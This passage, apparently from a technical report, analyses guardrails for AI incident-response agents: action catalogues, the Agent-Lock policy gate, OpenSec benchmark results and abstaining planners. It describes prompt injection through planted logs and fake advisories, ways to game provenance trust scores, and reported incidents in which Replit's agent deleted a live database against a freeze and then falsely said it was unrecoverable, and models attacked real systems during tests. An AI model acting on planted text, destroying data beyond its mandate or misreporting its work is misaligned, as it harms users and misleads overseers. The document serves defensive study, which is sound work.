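Most of this is easy to fix. The software knows the whole plan and the whole catalogue in advance, so it can test every action before executing any:

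> start only if *a* ∈ *C* for every *a* in the plan

It could calculate the risk scores at the same point and collect the approvals together. The Validators receive the catalogue when they review a plan, so they might catch an unlisted action, but a few lines of ordinary code would catch every one.

A call that passes the advance checks can still fail during execution, for example because laptop-17 is offline. A CACAO playbook can include steps for that case, but Agentra's published loop runs a list of actions in order and has no branch for failure.

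The right response to a refusal or failure depends on how the actions are related. Blocking the domain doesn't depend on the email, so the software should still block the domain if the email is refused or fails. But suppose a plan cancels a stolen access key used by the payroll program and then issues a new one. If the loop stops between those two actions, the payroll program can't log in. A safe design would need a record of which actions belong together, and neither a catalogue entry nor a risk score for a single action contains that information.

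### Changes after the approval

Step 6 checks for changed state, because d.moreau may return laptop-17 to the IT department and receive another machine while the plan waits for the analyst. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because a program checks a fact and acts on it later, when it may no longer be true.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks for agents that handle bank accounts, calendars, messages and the like. In 56 of them, something the agent had read could change before the agent relied on it. The subject has received little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) places only two papers in this category, including theirs.

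Agentra's check sensibly comes after the slowest step, but it runs once for the whole plan, before the first action, and a plan with ten actions may take several minutes to execute. In that time another analyst might reconnect a machine, or a server might take over from one that has failed. Agentra's own actions also change the systems. The sanity check should catch some of those effects, such as a later step that needs a server an earlier step has isolated, but Patel and colleagues describe it as a test of the plan's internal consistency, so it would not detect what other people have done in the meantime.

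Repeating the check before every action would help but add some delay. Another approach is to combine the check and the action. When Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tools into single operations, the average gap between the two steps fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A SOC could replace `isolate_host` with an operation that takes a user's name, looks up that person's current laptop and isolates it immediately. The agent could then no longer supply an outdated machine name, but it could still supply the wrong user, and the inventory would have to be correct.

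### Dry runs and rollback in AgentSOC

AgentSOC, which also assembles its playbooks from predefined actions, has features that would help with a half-executed plan. Its five actions are to revoke a session, restrict privileges, require a second login factor, quarantine access or only monitor. They are narrow, and staff can reverse most of them without much trouble. To choose among possible responses, it calculates

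> score = α × containment − β × business impact

where α and β are weights that the organization sets. In the published example, a finance employee's stolen password leads to suspicious activity on the workstation ws-fin-27. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the results are:

| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate ws-fin-27 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the employee's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
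| Monitor only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

Agentra's risk score determines who must approve an action, whereas this one compares the alternatives, including doing almost nothing. Its ranking depends heavily on the weights. If business impact runs from 0 to 1, as the figures suggest, isolating a machine with the maximum impact would still score 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.344, more than three times the score for monitoring. The formula would therefore recommend isolating even the payroll server on payday, and only the separate rule that sends high-impact playbooks to an analyst would prevent the isolation.

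If AgentSOC's dry run includes the catalogue check, it could reveal the refused email in the example above before anyone isolates the laptop. It can't predict that a real command will fail halfway, or that someone will swap a laptop between the dry run and the real run.

Rollback means undoing actions that have already taken effect. *AgentSOC* includes rollback paths in its design but lists working connections to security products that support rollback as future work. The demonstration covered one incident on a made-up network of 50 machines and used only dry runs, so there was nothing to roll back.

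Even a working rollback would sometimes be the wrong response to a refusal. In the phished employee's case, undoing the completed steps would reconnect an infected laptop and might restore a password that the attacker knows. The SOC would do better to leave both steps in place, block the domain and phone the manager.

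## Agent-Lock: checking the target and the situation as well as the action

Agentra's risk score depends partly on the target, but it only determines who must approve an action. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) describes Agent-Lock, a policy gate that blocks some calls outright because of their target. Addington argues that an agent loses its main advantage, speed, if a person reviews every decision. Agent-Lock is therefore meant to run without an analyst most of the time. It executes allowed actions immediately, blocks forbidden ones, and pages a person only about the cases in between.

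### The request and the registers

The model has to put each request into a fixed format. For the phished employee's laptop, the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "action_type": "ISOLATE_HOST",
  "target": "laptop-17",
  "justification": "Malware from a phishing email",
  "risk_level": "HIGH",
  "preconditions": [{
    "name": "malware_confirmed",
    "source": "endpoint_security",
    "artifact_ref": "log-8841",
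    "confidence": 0.95
  }],
  "rollback_plan": "reconnect laptop-17"
}
```

Software rejects anything that doesn't fit the format. A rule engine, written in ordinary Python with no language model, then compares the request with seven registers.

| Register | Contents | In the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Each machine's owner and its tier, from 0 (most critical) to 3 | laptop-17 is in tier 3 |
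| Identities | Roles such as executive, administrator or service account | d.moreau is not an administrator |
| Time | Business hours, maintenance windows and periods when nobody may change anything | No maintenance is under way |
| Changes | Approved change tickets, with their scope and the actions they permit | No ticket explains the laptop's behaviour |
| Budgets | How many disruptive actions the agent may take per machine or account in a given period | The agent has isolated nothing today |
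| Topology | The connections that monitoring and login systems depend on | Nothing depends on laptop-17 |
| Provenance | How far to trust each source of evidence | The laptop's security software has a good record |

A SOC could use these registers to record things that a catalogue entry cannot express, such as a rule that nobody may disturb the payroll server on payday.

Addington describes the gate as deny-by-default, but the sample rules in the paper's appendix each end by returning "allow". That is safe if the engine requires every rule to return "allow" and the format check rejects unknown action types. Otherwise an action that no rule covers gets through, and Addington acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap. So a SOC that adopts this design should still run the catalogue check, *a* ∈ *C*, before the other rules.

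### Isolating a laptop and isolating a domain controller

A domain controller is a server that checks passwords and manages accounts for a company's Windows network. Agent-Lock would put it in tier 0, and its most important rule concerns that tier:

> block *a*(*x*) if *a* ∈ *D* and tier(*x*) = 0

*D* is the set of disruptive actions. Addington's examples are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules.

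The calls `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)` and `isolate_host(host = dc-01)` both pass the catalogue check because they use a listed action. But dc-01 is a domain controller, so the tier-0 rule blocks the second call, regardless of what the model has read or what it wrote in the justification. The tier-0 rule does not apply to the laptop, so whether the first call is allowed depends on the other rules, such as the one that requires trustworthy evidence.

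Blocking this action is usually right, since isolating a domain controller can stop a whole company from logging in. But that central role also makes domain controllers attractive to attackers. According to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025), intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and in more than 35% of cases one is the main machine spreading the ransomware. In those cases Agent-Lock would refuse the action that might stop the attack. After a block, its published loop returns an error to the agent and writes a log entry, but doesn't page anyone. A SOC would do better to change the verdict for these calls from "block" to "escalate".

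Another remedy is to use a narrower action. Microsoft supports full automatic isolation only on workstations. For critical machines, it offers containment that blocks the attacker's activity while the machine keeps handling logins. In one ransomware attack on a manufacturer, Microsoft's software had already contained three compromised accounts when the intruder used a fourth to log in to the domain controller. The software then contained that account and the domain controller, which blocked the attempt to encrypt other machines over the network. Microsoft's documentation advises customers not to exclude assets from automatic responses altogether. Microsoft is describing its own product, but the approach suits a catalogue. A SOC could add an entry such as `restrict_domain_controller`, leave it out of *D*, and keep the ban on isolation.

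### Fifty synthetic incidents

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 cases, running each five times. To make the cases, Addington added invented SOC records to data from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of network traffic. Twenty were clear threats and 15 were unusual but harmless events. Ten contained planted instructions, and five were spoofed logs that implicated the organization's own systems.

| | No guard | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
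|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threats: correct action executed | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmless anomalies: violations | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Planted instructions and spoofed logs: violations | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock prevented every violation, meaning any executed action that was destructive or incorrect, but it also wrongly refused 6% of the valid actions. Its checks added 54 milliseconds on average to a process in which the model alone took two to five seconds. These drawbacks are small compared with the benefit, if the result holds elsewhere.

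The middle column is the closest available measure of what a bare catalogue achieves, because a format check also lets through a listed action with the wrong target. The format check made little difference. In the last row, which covers 75 runs, the percentages fit 17 violations with no guard and 14 with the format check, assuming Addington rounded down.

The comparison is inexact in both directions. The format requires a justification, evidence and a rollback plan, so it can stop calls that a catalogue would pass. But a SOC can choose a shorter list of actions than the format allows, and a catalogue without `SHUTDOWN` would prevent every shutdown. Addington doesn't break the violations down by action type, so nobody can work out how many a particular catalogue would have stopped.

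The zero violation counts also call for some caution. Five runs of the same case provide little more information than one, and zero violations in 15 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. Addington also wrote both the cases and the rules.

A further experiment suggests that the check on sources of evidence mattered most against planted instructions. Of the 10 injections, 8 succeeded with the check switched off and none with it on. This seems inconsistent with the 22% in the table, since eight cases would be more than half of the 15 in that row. Perhaps an injection counted as successful in this experiment if it worked in any of the five runs. Either way, asset tiers alone would have left the agent open to most of these injections.

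*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what format checks catch. Its model may choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an IP address, killing a process or disabling a user, and software checks that each argument has the right form. Given 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, the model proposed 41 actions. All of them waited for manual approval, and none were executed.

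For a password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals were correct. For a malicious program, the model rightly proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The format check would have refused that call because the value did not look like a process number, but it would have accepted the number of the wrong process.

In the third attack, an intruder was using a valid account. The model proposed four times to block the intruder's IP address but never proposed disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a failure contained by the action list, since blocking an address is a permitted action. The block itself would have done little harm, but the intruder could have logged in again from another address.

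### The theorem and its proof

Addington also proves a safety property. If the tier-0 rule is in force, then in any decision where an attacker has manipulated at most one log record, no executed action can disrupt a tier-0 asset. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The asset register labels tier-0 assets correctly and treats unknown machines as tier 0.
2. The APIs carry out allowed actions faithfully, with no side effects beyond those that the system models.
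3. The attacker can manipulate at most one of the log records used in a decision and cannot change Agent-Lock's code or the asset register.

Agent-Lock executes a call only if the engine returns "allow". The engine always returns "block" for a disruptive action on a tier-0 asset, and this rule depends only on the type of action and the target's tier, not on the log. A false log entry can therefore lead the model to request such an action, but the engine will still block it.

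The proof depends on the second half of the assumption, that the attacker cannot touch the code or the register. The limit of one falsified log record is unnecessary here, because the same argument works if the attacker falsifies a thousand.

The theorem does not protect a payroll server in tier 1, and its strength depends on which actions *D* includes. Addington's examples of disruptive actions leave out killing a process and blocking an IP address, although either could put a domain controller out of service. The sample code in the appendix applies the rule to even fewer actions, only shutdown and isolation.

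### Wrong labels, old labels and indirect effects

In February 2025, a missing label contributed to an outage at Cloudflare, which provides network and storage services to websites. An employee responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service, disabled the gateway to all of R2 instead of the reported site. Every customer operation on R2 failed for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Disabling a product was a permitted response to abuse, but the abuse-handling software had no rule to recognize the company's own accounts and protect them.

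A person made this mistake, but an agent with the same permissions could have too. Much like Agent-Lock, one of Cloudflare's first fixes was a rule that checks the target, and it prevents anyone from disabling services that run in internal accounts. The company also began to change how it creates those accounts, so that protection would no longer depend on each team remembering to tag them.

Recovery was slow partly because the internal tool for switching R2 back on relied on R2. Agent-Lock's requests include a rollback plan, such as "reconnect laptop-17", but the tool for reconnecting the laptop may no longer work.

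A label that was correct when assigned can also go out of date. Agent-Lock copies its asset register from the company's inventory every hour and keeps tiers in a cache for up to 60 minutes, so a label could be an hour old, or nearly two if the delays add up. Suppose staff turn a tier-3 test server into a domain controller just after an update. Until the new label arrives, the agent can still isolate it.

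The default for unknown machines protects a new domain controller that nobody has registered yet, but it doesn't help with a machine whose role has changed. It also protects some machines that should be isolated. If an intruder plugs a laptop into a network socket in a meeting room, the laptop won't be in any inventory, so Agent-Lock treats it as one of the company's most critical systems and refuses to isolate it. Here too, paging a person would be better than blocking the call.

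*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a stricter treatment of old information. In its example policy, an agent whose change records are missing or stale can only propose containment, not carry it out automatically. The paper illustrates the danger with an invented case in which an agent sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this approved migration for ransomware and isolates the server, interrupting a service that customers use. An age limit on records would send such a case to a person if the migration ticket had not yet reached the agent's copy. However, the agent would also stop acting on its own whenever the connection to the change system failed.

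Information can also become outdated between the check and the action, as happened in the October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, a slow program applied an old plan of network addresses, relying on an earlier check that was no longer valid. A second program then deleted that plan, which removed every address for the DynamoDB database service in one region. AWS services that depended on DynamoDB there also went down.

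Dependencies between assets are the weak point in the theorem's second assumption, which is that the system models all side effects. A domain controller often runs as a virtual machine on a physical server. Suppose the register correctly puts the domain controller in tier 0 but puts the physical server, vm-host-04, in tier 2. The call `isolate_host(host = vm-host-04)` then passes the tier-0 rule and takes the domain controller offline. The theorem excludes this case only by assumption. The proof establishes that no listed disruptive action will *target* a tier-0 asset, which is weaker than establishing that none will disrupt one.

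A SOC could give every machine the tier of the most critical system that depends on it:

> effective tier(*x*) = the lowest tier number among *x* and everything that depends on *x*

That would protect vm-host-04, provided somebody has recorded the dependency. It would also move many switches and storage systems into tier 0, where the agent could no longer isolate them.

### Budgets and reachability

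Agent-Lock has a separate rule for indirect effects. It keeps a list of core monitoring and login systems, and it blocks any sequence of actions that, according to its topology register, would cut one of them off from the SOC. Suppose two servers forward logs and either is enough to keep a core system visible. The agent may isolate one of them, but the gate then blocks a call to isolate the other, even though it would have allowed that call before the first server was isolated.

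The rule is only as reliable as its map of the links between systems, and a link like the one between Cloudflare's repair tool and R2 is easy to leave out of any such map. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, which first tries each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to see whether other systems would fail. Its example is quarantining the only DNS server, which would leave computers unable to find one another by name. The paper includes no measurements of how well the simulation predicts such failures.

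Budgets limit how much the agent can do in a given time. Without them, an agent with the four-item catalogue could, in the worst case, isolate every computer in the company. With a limit of ten isolations per hour, for example, it could isolate only ten before a person has to look.

Under one of Addington's rules, the gate escalates if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in less than 60 seconds. An agent that isolates three laptops a minute never triggers this rule and can isolate 180 in an hour. A quota for each machine doesn't help, since the agent needs to isolate each laptop only once. The SOC would also need a limit on the total over a longer period. The gate should also assign the risk level itself. In Addington's sample request, the model sets the risk level and rates an isolation as high-risk, so a rule that counts only medium-risk actions might not count it.

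Ordinary automation also needs limits on how much it can do. Load balancers spread traffic across servers, and InfoQ (2025) reports that after the October outage AWS planned to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove when health checks fail.

A real emergency can use up an agent's budget. According to Microsoft, ransomware can encrypt hundreds or thousands of devices within minutes, so an agent limited to ten isolations an hour would fall behind almost immediately. Agent-Lock's counting rule sensibly escalates instead of blocking, so that a person can raise the limit.

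Addington's experiments tested only the checks on individual plans, not any of these sequence rules. Addington lists long sequences of actions and outdated registers among the next things to test.

### Outages that defenders cause themselves

An intruder who cannot shut down a company's server may be able to get the company to do it. If false records make an important system look hostile, a defender who reacts automatically may use their own permissions to cut it off, causing an outage. Koutidis and colleagues include this among the three attacker goals their design must withstand.

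The problem is much older than language models. In *Automated IDS response*, a post to a mailing list for firewall specialists, Graham (2000) advised against reconfiguring a firewall after every hostile probe, partly because anyone can fake one. Graham took a probe more seriously when the defender's own machine answered it, because the answer is harder for an outsider to fake.

Agents that repair IT systems have the same weakness. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that manipulate the data these agents read. Schneier's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* mentions harmful repairs such as replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version.

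The tier-0 rule prevents the agent from isolating a domain controller, even if false evidence points to one. The rule doesn't protect the domain of the company's bank, because that domain isn't in the asset register. An agent might block it after reading a planted line in a phishing email. The gate couldn't treat every unknown domain as tier 0, because then the agent could never block an attacker's domain.

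For targets like these, Agent-Lock relies on its provenance register. The gate refuses to block an IP address unless the evidence comes from a source whose trust score is above a threshold, and a similar rule could cover domains. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and changes after every incident:

> new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × *g*

Here *g* is 1 if the evidence turned out good and 0 if it was bad, and η sets how fast the score moves. If η is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8, a source with a score of 0.85 falls to 0.765 after one bad outcome, and the agent can no longer act on that source.

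Addington proves that bad outcomes can only shrink the set of actions that pass this check. Good outcomes enlarge it. With the same numbers, a source that starts at 0.5 passes the threshold after nine good outcomes, so an attacker could build trust in a source they control by keeping it accurate for a while.

A more basic weakness of the sample code is that it looks up the score of whatever source the request names, and the model writes the request. A model misled by the planted line could name the laptop's security software as its source. To prevent this, the gate would have to fetch log-8841 itself and check that the record supports the claim.

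Asking for a second source helps only if the two sources are independent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking whether different kinds of monitoring data agree, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. For example, a firewall and a log server may record the same forged address because one copied it from the other. The SOC can protect the bank more simply by keeping a short list of outside services that the agent may never block, whatever the evidence appears to show.

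## Permitted actions on the wrong target: OpenSec and production incidents

An agent that blocks the domain of its company's bank has used a permitted action on the wrong target. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still influence which action and argument their model chooses from its closed list. *OpenSec* (Barnes, January 2026) measured how often models choose badly. In its simulation, a model can contain an attack with `isolate_host`, `block_domain` and `reset_user`. The SOC in the phished employee example has the same three actions in its catalogue.

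### An attack that continues during the investigation

Each episode simulates one intrusion. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches valuable data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, but software limits it to moves that fit the scenario. The defending model has 15 steps to search logs, open emails, read alerts and take containment actions, and it finishes by submitting a report. The attacker keeps advancing during the investigation unless the defender contains the attack.

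Every scenario includes both genuine evidence and planted instructions, and each item is marked to show how far to trust it. Software compares the calls the model executed with the scenario's answer key, which lists the correct targets. A model that recommends isolating a computer in its report but doesn't make the call gets no credit. This is stricter than Agentra's evaluation, which compared only labels.

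The score has four parts:

> score = attribution + containment − 2 × violations − 0.1 × steps

Attribution rewards the model for correctly identifying the details of the attack. Containment adds 1 point for each correct action and deducts 0.5 for each wrong one, with deductions capped at 1 point per type of action. The model therefore loses 1 point whether it isolates two wrong computers or five, apart from the small penalty for each step. A violation is a call containing something that appears only in planted text, such as a domain name.

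Barnes warns that a model can score well by containing nearly everything, and therefore also reports separate rates. The two most useful are

> wrong-target rate = episodes with at least one wrong containment action / all episodes
>
> evidence rate = containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence about the target / all containment actions

### Correct targets, with wrong ones added

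Barnes (2026) gives these results for the four models in the original test, each of which ran 40 episodes:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Wrong-target rate | Evidence rate | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

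When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against something harmless. In the phished employee's case, this would be like isolating laptop-17 and then a colleague's laptop too.

A catalogue check would have passed every wrong action in the test, because each was a call to one of the three listed operations. The short list did limit the mistakes to ones that staff in a real company could reverse. But reversing them takes time, and Barnes points out that each mistaken isolation also leads to a review of what went wrong.

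The wrong-target rate makes the models look less accurate than they were, because one mistake is enough to count against a whole episode. Barnes also reports the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions, and calls it "blast radius", though not in Agentra's sense. The ratio was 0.45 for GPT-5.2. If it covers all 40 episodes together, the share of GPT-5.2's containment actions that were wrong is

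> 0.45 / (1 + 0.45) ≈ 31%

The same calculation gives between 29% and 31% for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment actions in 25 episodes and hit a wrong target in 18 of them, or 72%. It was therefore about as accurate as GPT-5.2 when it acted, and had a lower wrong-target rate mainly because it acted less often.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in its other 15 episodes. It investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report, and the attacker reached the final stage every time. Barnes deliberately left a penalty for this out of OpenSec's score to concentrate on unnecessary actions, but an agent that never acted would have a perfect wrong-target rate of 0%. A SOC choosing between agents would also need to know how many attacks each one failed to stop.

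An attacker can also encourage inaction. Canale found that a model sorting alerts dismissed more real attacks when the attacker had written a cover story into the logs.

GPT-5.2 repeatedly made the same mistakes, isolating the second machine in the scenario (the one the attacker moves to) and blocking harmless domains such as `billing.example.com` and `hr-portal.com`. Barnes thinks the model had learned in training that such targets are usually important and acted on that instead of the evidence. Predictable mistakes like these are easier to prevent than random ones. A SOC could run its agent on simulated incidents, note which legitimate services it tends to block, and put them on a deny-list before giving the agent real tools.

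Isolating the second machine may not always be a mistake. In Barnes's example episode, GPT-5.2 began containment before the attacker had moved to that machine, so isolating it then would have been premature. Once the attacker has reached it, many analysts would isolate it too.

### Looking at evidence before acting

The low evidence rates suggest a simple rule of refusing any containment action unless the agent has first looked at trusted evidence about the target. This rule would have refused about 62% of GPT-5.2's containment actions. Only about 31% of all its containment actions were wrong, so at least three in ten were correct ones that the rule would have refused. The model could then have looked up the evidence and tried again, using a step or two of its 15.

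But the rule would not have stopped every mistake. Barnes later tested Claude Opus 4.6, and the published ratio implies that about 44% of the model's containment actions were wrong. Only 37% of its actions came without a check, so some of the wrong ones must have followed a check. OpenSec counts a check if the model has fetched trusted evidence that mentions the target. A log entry can mention a computer only because someone logged in to it that morning, which is no reason to isolate it. To catch such mistakes, a gate would have to examine the content of the evidence, which is much harder to do with fixed rules.

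### How far to trust the percentages

Barnes sometimes describes the wrong-target rate as the share of episodes that the agent should have left alone. This is misleading because every episode contains a real attack and at least one correct target. OpenSec therefore does not show how its agents would handle false alarms, which make up most alerts in a real SOC. Agentra's poor results on mislabelled harmless events are more relevant to that question.

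Forty episodes also leave a wide margin of error. GPT-5.2's 82.5% is consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45% with one from about 31% to 60%. Barnes describes 60 test scenarios, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, but also says each model ran 40 episodes at the "standard" level. If both statements are right, each model must have repeated some scenarios, which could make the real margins wider.

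The figures have also changed. A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 gives wrong-target rates of 97% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 90% for DeepSeek 3.2 and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are 15 to 40 percentage points higher than the rates in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate in both sets, so its ranking is fairly reliable, but the exact percentages are not.

The test conditions may have made the models hastier. According to the project's leaderboard (OpenSec, 2026), each reply was limited to 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 used no extra reasoning before answering. The prompt also listed all the containment tools and showed how to call them, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

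No people took the test, so nobody knows how experienced analysts would have done with the same evidence and the same 15 steps. Some would probably also have isolated an extra machine to be safe. OpenSec also covers only one kind of intrusion, in a simulation where a wrong action affects no real users.

### Newer models

The models in the original test are now well out of date. Barnes extended it to eight models in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 took containment actions in every episode and had wrong-target rates of 92.5% and 97.5%, both higher than their predecessor's. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest evidence rate of the eight, at 72.2%.

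These results weaken one explanation Barnes suggests for Claude Sonnet 4.5's caution, which is that the principles Anthropic publishes for its models give priority to safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also Anthropic models, but they were not cautious at all.

The two newer Claude models were also easier to mislead with planted text that looked like ordinary security material, such as a fake advisory. Claude Opus 4.6 made a call based on such text in 45% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5%, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions worked in at most 7.5% of episodes for any model. An attacker who wants a SOC to block its own bank would therefore do better with text that resembles a normal security notice.

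Later evaluations cover more recent models but test other parts of incident response. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs from a public security contest and asked 31 questions about two attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, and two versions of GPT-5.6 earned more than 91%. These scores are probably too high, because the contest is old, its answers are public, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. Even a perfect score would not show that a model acts only on the right targets, since the models in OpenSec also found the real threat and then acted against other targets.

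*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on disk copies from ten computers that attackers had broken into. The models examined the copies and wrote repair plans. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% for finding the problems and planning the repairs. All the models were weaker at planning repairs than at finding problems, typically because they proposed an obvious first fix and left out the rest. No model found every problem and planned every repair on any of the ten computers. The models did not carry out the repairs, and the marking scheme lists only problems that a plan should deal with, so the scores show little about how much else a plan would disrupt.

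*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents for different organizations worked together, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It reports no case in which an agent went back to the source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent filed an incident record that named the correct computer in its text but a decoy in the field for containment. In the study's security scenarios, one agent has secret instructions to cover something up, so the mismatch was probably deliberate. It still shows a risk in the approval step, because an analyst who reads the text would see the right computer, but software that executes the plan would take its target from the field.

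### A planner that abstains

An agent that doubts its own choice could ask for help before acting. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* builds this into a planner that advises a security operator. At each stage of a response, the planner works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several candidate actions, three in the experiments.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts how many more actions the recovery would need afterwards.
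3. Software measures how closely the predictions agree.
4. If they agree closely enough, the planner selects the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains and asks for feedback, either from an expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the system.
5. After feedback, the model proposes new candidates and the process repeats.

The measure of agreement is

> consistency = exp(−(β / *N*) × Σ (*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²)

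Here *N* is the number of candidates, *T*ᵢ is the prediction for candidate *i*, and *T̄* is the average prediction. Consistency is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out, and the constant β sets how quickly it falls. The researchers set β to 0.9 and had the planner abstain when consistency was 0.9 or less. If the three predictions are 5, 5 and 6 actions, the squared differences add up to about 0.67 and the consistency is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, so the planner abstains. With whole-number predictions, it acts only if all three are the same.

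The planner has a mathematical guarantee against hallucinated actions, which the researchers define as actions that do not shorten the expected recovery. Isolating a computer that has nothing to do with the attack is one example, so the definition covers most wrong targets. To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of candidates from which the planner would have selected a hallucinated action. They ranked these sets by consistency and used the value of the 96th. If a new bad set comes from the same distribution as those 100, its consistency is equally likely to fall at any of the 101 positions in the ranking. Its chance of landing above the 96th is therefore

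> 5 / 101 ≈ 4.95%

When the candidate that the planner would select is bad, the planner acts on it at most 5% of the time. More than 5% of its actions can still be bad. If half of all candidate sets are bad, for example, and the planner acts on 5% of those and 50% of the good ones, about 9% of its actions are bad. The guarantee also covers only one set of candidates at a time. If the model produced five bad sets in a row, and the planner had an independent 5% chance of acting on each, the chance that it acted on at least one would be about 23%.

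The assumption about the distribution requires new incidents to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. This is hard to meet in security because an attacker who plants false evidence is trying to create a situation the defenders have not seen before.

Consistency also measures agreement about the length of the recovery and ignores the target. Suppose the three candidate actions are isolating laptop-17, isolating laptop-71 and isolating the payroll server, and the model predicts five further actions after each. Consistency is then 1, the maximum, even though the candidates disagree about which computer to isolate, and the planner picks one at random. A model with a tendency like GPT-5.2's might propose the same wrong computer three times, which would also give a consistency of 1. The method should work best when the model is guessing and its predictions vary.

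The experiments covered 25 incidents from four public datasets. The planner hallucinated 2% of its actions with the abstention step and 6% without it. Its recoveries averaged about 12 actions, so if errors were independent, the step would reduce the share of recoveries with at least one hallucinated action from 52% to 22%. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

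The planner used a small open model fine-tuned for this work. It still needed fewer actions than much larger models, averaging 12.0, while the next best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 16.2. Part of that advantage probably came from the feedback, which explained why a rejected action would or would not have worked. A SOC would have to get such explanations from an analyst, who may be unavailable, or from a virtual copy of its network, which has to match the real one.

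### Replit's agent and a live database

In July 2025, an agent did serious damage with access it already had. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

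When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the agent's access is a more useful explanation. It could run destructive commands on the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction to the model. SaaStr writes that Replit's product had no way to enforce a freeze.

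A policy gate could have enforced the freeze by limiting the catalogue to read-only actions, such as `read_records`, until the freeze ended. Replit's announced fixes included a similar mode, in which users can plan with the agent but the agent can't change anything.

Outside a freeze, a catalogue would probably have allowed the deletion. Developers often delete test records, so an agent that builds apps needs an action like `delete_records`. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live data at the time. Calls to delete test data and customer data would therefore have named the same action and database. Checking the arguments would have helped only if something in the call had marked the records as live.

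Replit's main remedy was to give each app separate development and live databases, and to restrict the agent to the development database by default. The underlying design fault was that the agent's access covered both development and live use. With separate databases, a gate can distinguish `delete_records(database = test)` from `delete_records(database = live)`, and an agent without a password for the live database cannot delete anything there even if the gate wrongly allows the call.

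Narrower actions would not have removed all the danger. An agent with only `update_record` can overwrite 1,200 records with blanks, one at a time, unless a budget stops it. A catalogue also does not control what the agent tells people. If Lemkin had believed that the data was gone, he might have started over. In response, Replit gave the agent access to its backup documentation, which should make such answers more accurate, but anyone who loses data should still check the backups independently.

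### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The following year, models from Anthropic attacked real organizations during pre-release tests rather than in production use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models, which included Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access during cybersecurity evaluations. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

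According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection where Python programmers download code.

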